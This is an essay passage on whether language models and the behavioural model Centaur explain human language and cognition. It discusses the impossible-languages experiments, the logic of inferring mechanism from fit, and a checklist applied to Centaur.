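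Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that children learn from several orders of magnitude less language than language models do, and that this was the mystery Chomsky had pointed to. They compared studying language models to understand human language with studying aeroplanes to understand how birds fly. They also held that a scientific theory must give an explanation people can interpret. Roni Katzir objected that the models do not separate what is grammatical from what is probable. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a common type of mistake, and a sentence about a walrus who audits cathedrals is very rare, yet English speakers know that only the first is ungrammatical.

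In closing remarks on a journal's discussion of the dispute, Chesi (2025) points out that many critics had targeted particular trained models rather than the architecture. This difference affects which theory is being tested. A trained model corresponds at best to one adult's knowledge of a language. The untrained network, with its learning procedure, corresponds to what a child brings to learning a language, which is the subject of Chomsky's theory.

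In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn languages that humans can learn and languages that they can't equally easily. This is a testable prediction about the untrained network. If it is true, such programs cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. For instance, no known language decides where to put a word ending by counting, although a programmer would find such a rule simple.

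Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered 100 million words of English to create a series of artificial languages and trained a small network, GPT-2, from scratch on each.

- In some languages they shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length.
- In others they reversed all or part of each sentence.
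- In the subtlest, they moved the ending of the verb. "The dog chases the cat round the garden" became "The dog chase the cat round the -s garden", with the ending always four words after the verb.

The network learned ordinary English most efficiently. It did nearly as well on the languages with the moved ending, though it was slower to expect the ending in the right place. It did worst on random shuffling and somewhat better on fixed shuffling. Kallini and colleagues concluded that Chomsky's claim was wrong, at least for this network.

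The results with shuffled words are not very informative, because random order removes information that any learner would need. The moved ending is a fairer test, but the linguist Tim Hunter found a flaw in it. In the ordinary version the ending is right next to the verb, so the impossible version both uses counting and puts the ending farther away. The distance, rather than the counting, may have caused the networks' difficulty. Hunter suggested comparing the counting rule with one that puts the ending equally far from the verb but places it by phrases, as human languages do.

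Two studies from 2025 extended the method to more languages and reached different conclusions. Xiulin Yang and colleagues used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly preferred the real ones to their impossible versions. As long as phrases stayed together, however, it did not distinguish word orders that occur in the world's languages from orders that never do. Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues used a wider set of alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most of the impossible languages as easily as the real ones. Together, the studies suggest that these networks have some preference for language-like order, perhaps because nearby words are easier for them to relate, but that it is much weaker than whatever has shaped human languages.

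The debate also assumes more certainty than we have about how people would do on the same test. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese and some invented rules that no language uses, such as placing a word by counting. The participants learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, rose with learning only for the real rules. People may be able to learn an impossible rule as a puzzle, so even in people, ease of learning alone would not distinguish real rules from impossible ones.

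Language models are therefore strongest as how-possibly explanations. Their success disproves the claim that no general-purpose learner could produce grammatical English from text alone. It is still unknown whether one could do so from what a child hears, though training on child-sized datasets has gone better than many expected. There is much less support for the models as explanations of how people come to know a language or why languages resemble one another.

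### From fit to mechanism

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin examined the logic behind all these disputes in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). They observe that researchers often start from the reasonable premise that if a model works as people do, its output will match theirs. The researchers then find a match and conclude that the model works as people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could also have wet it. A failure to match, however, is valid evidence against the model.

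Scientists rarely prove anything by deduction, so a defender can answer that a match is still evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely the match would be if the model worked differently. Write $M$ for "same mechanism" and $F$ for the observed fit. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(\text{not } M \mid F)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(F \mid M)}{P(F \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Suppose a psychologist thinks a model has a 10% chance of sharing the human mechanism. If the model was trained to fit human choices, a good fit was likely either way, say 95% if it shares the mechanism and 85% if it doesn't. Seeing the fit raises her estimate only to about 11%. Now suppose instead that the model reproduces a strange effect it wasn't trained on, such as the one with the row of squares, and that the chance of this was 80% if it shares the mechanism and 10% if it doesn't. Her estimate rises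 from 10% to 47%. Guest and Martin's warning is therefore most serious for models like Centaur, which was trained to produce the match that people later cite as evidence.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's ability to explain is limited less by its opacity than by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Scientists often learn from models without knowing every detail of how they run. For example, a network that detects skin cancer from photographs can add to doctors' understanding because separate medical research links the appearance of a mole to disease. By this standard, even a complete description of Centaur's internal workings would not explain human thinking unless psychologists also had independent evidence that people use similar processes.

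Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins offer the best general reason to expect a link between learned models and human thinking. In two 2024 papers on explanatory models in neuroscience, they argue that a model can explain the brain at an abstract level without matching it cell by cell. No two people's brains match in that way either, so a model should only have to match a brain about as well as one brain matches another. Under what they call the contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Thousands of different devices can tell light from dark, but perhaps only a few designs can recognise any object in any position. Two systems that can both do this are therefore likely to have something important in common.

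The principle is plausible as a tendency, but "few" solutions may still be more than one. Networks have learned several ways to do modular addition, and beyond a certain point, networks that were better at recognizing objects were worse at predicting brain activity. The principle also gives Centaur less support than it gives a network trained to see. A vision network has to solve the same problem that people's eyes and brains solve. The people in Psych-101 were trying to win points or remember words, while Centaur was trained to predict what those people would do. Similarly, predicting a chess player's next move is a different task from playing chess, because a forecaster can use the player's bad habits without looking for a good move.

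### A checklist, applied to Centaur

These questions apply to any learned model proposed as an account of human thinking. The later ones need more evidence than the earlier ones, and a model does not have to satisfy them all if its makers claim only that it predicts.

| Question | Answer for Centaur |
|---|---|
| What do its makers claim? | That it predicts and simulates behaviour, as a step towards a unified theory |
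| Does it predict people it has not met? | Yes, better than hand-written models in all but one of the experiments compared |
| Does it predict people in new experiments? | Yes, better than Llama, by a modest margin |
| Does it use the information that people use? | Probably in most tasks, judging by smaller models, but in some it can do well from habits alone |
| Does it behave like people when it acts alone? | Disputed: Binz and colleagues say so for three games, but Namazova and colleagues found clear differences |
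| Does it share human limits? | No: it can recall 256 digits |
| Does it show that people could learn these abilities from experience? | No: it learned from far more text than anyone reads, and from records of what people chose |
| Has it passed experiments designed to separate its mechanism from others? | Not so far: ordinary language models came close to its fit on the two-step task |
| Does anyone know which algorithm it uses? | No |
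| Has it helped people to find an explanation they can read and test? | Yes, for one experiment on choosing between products |
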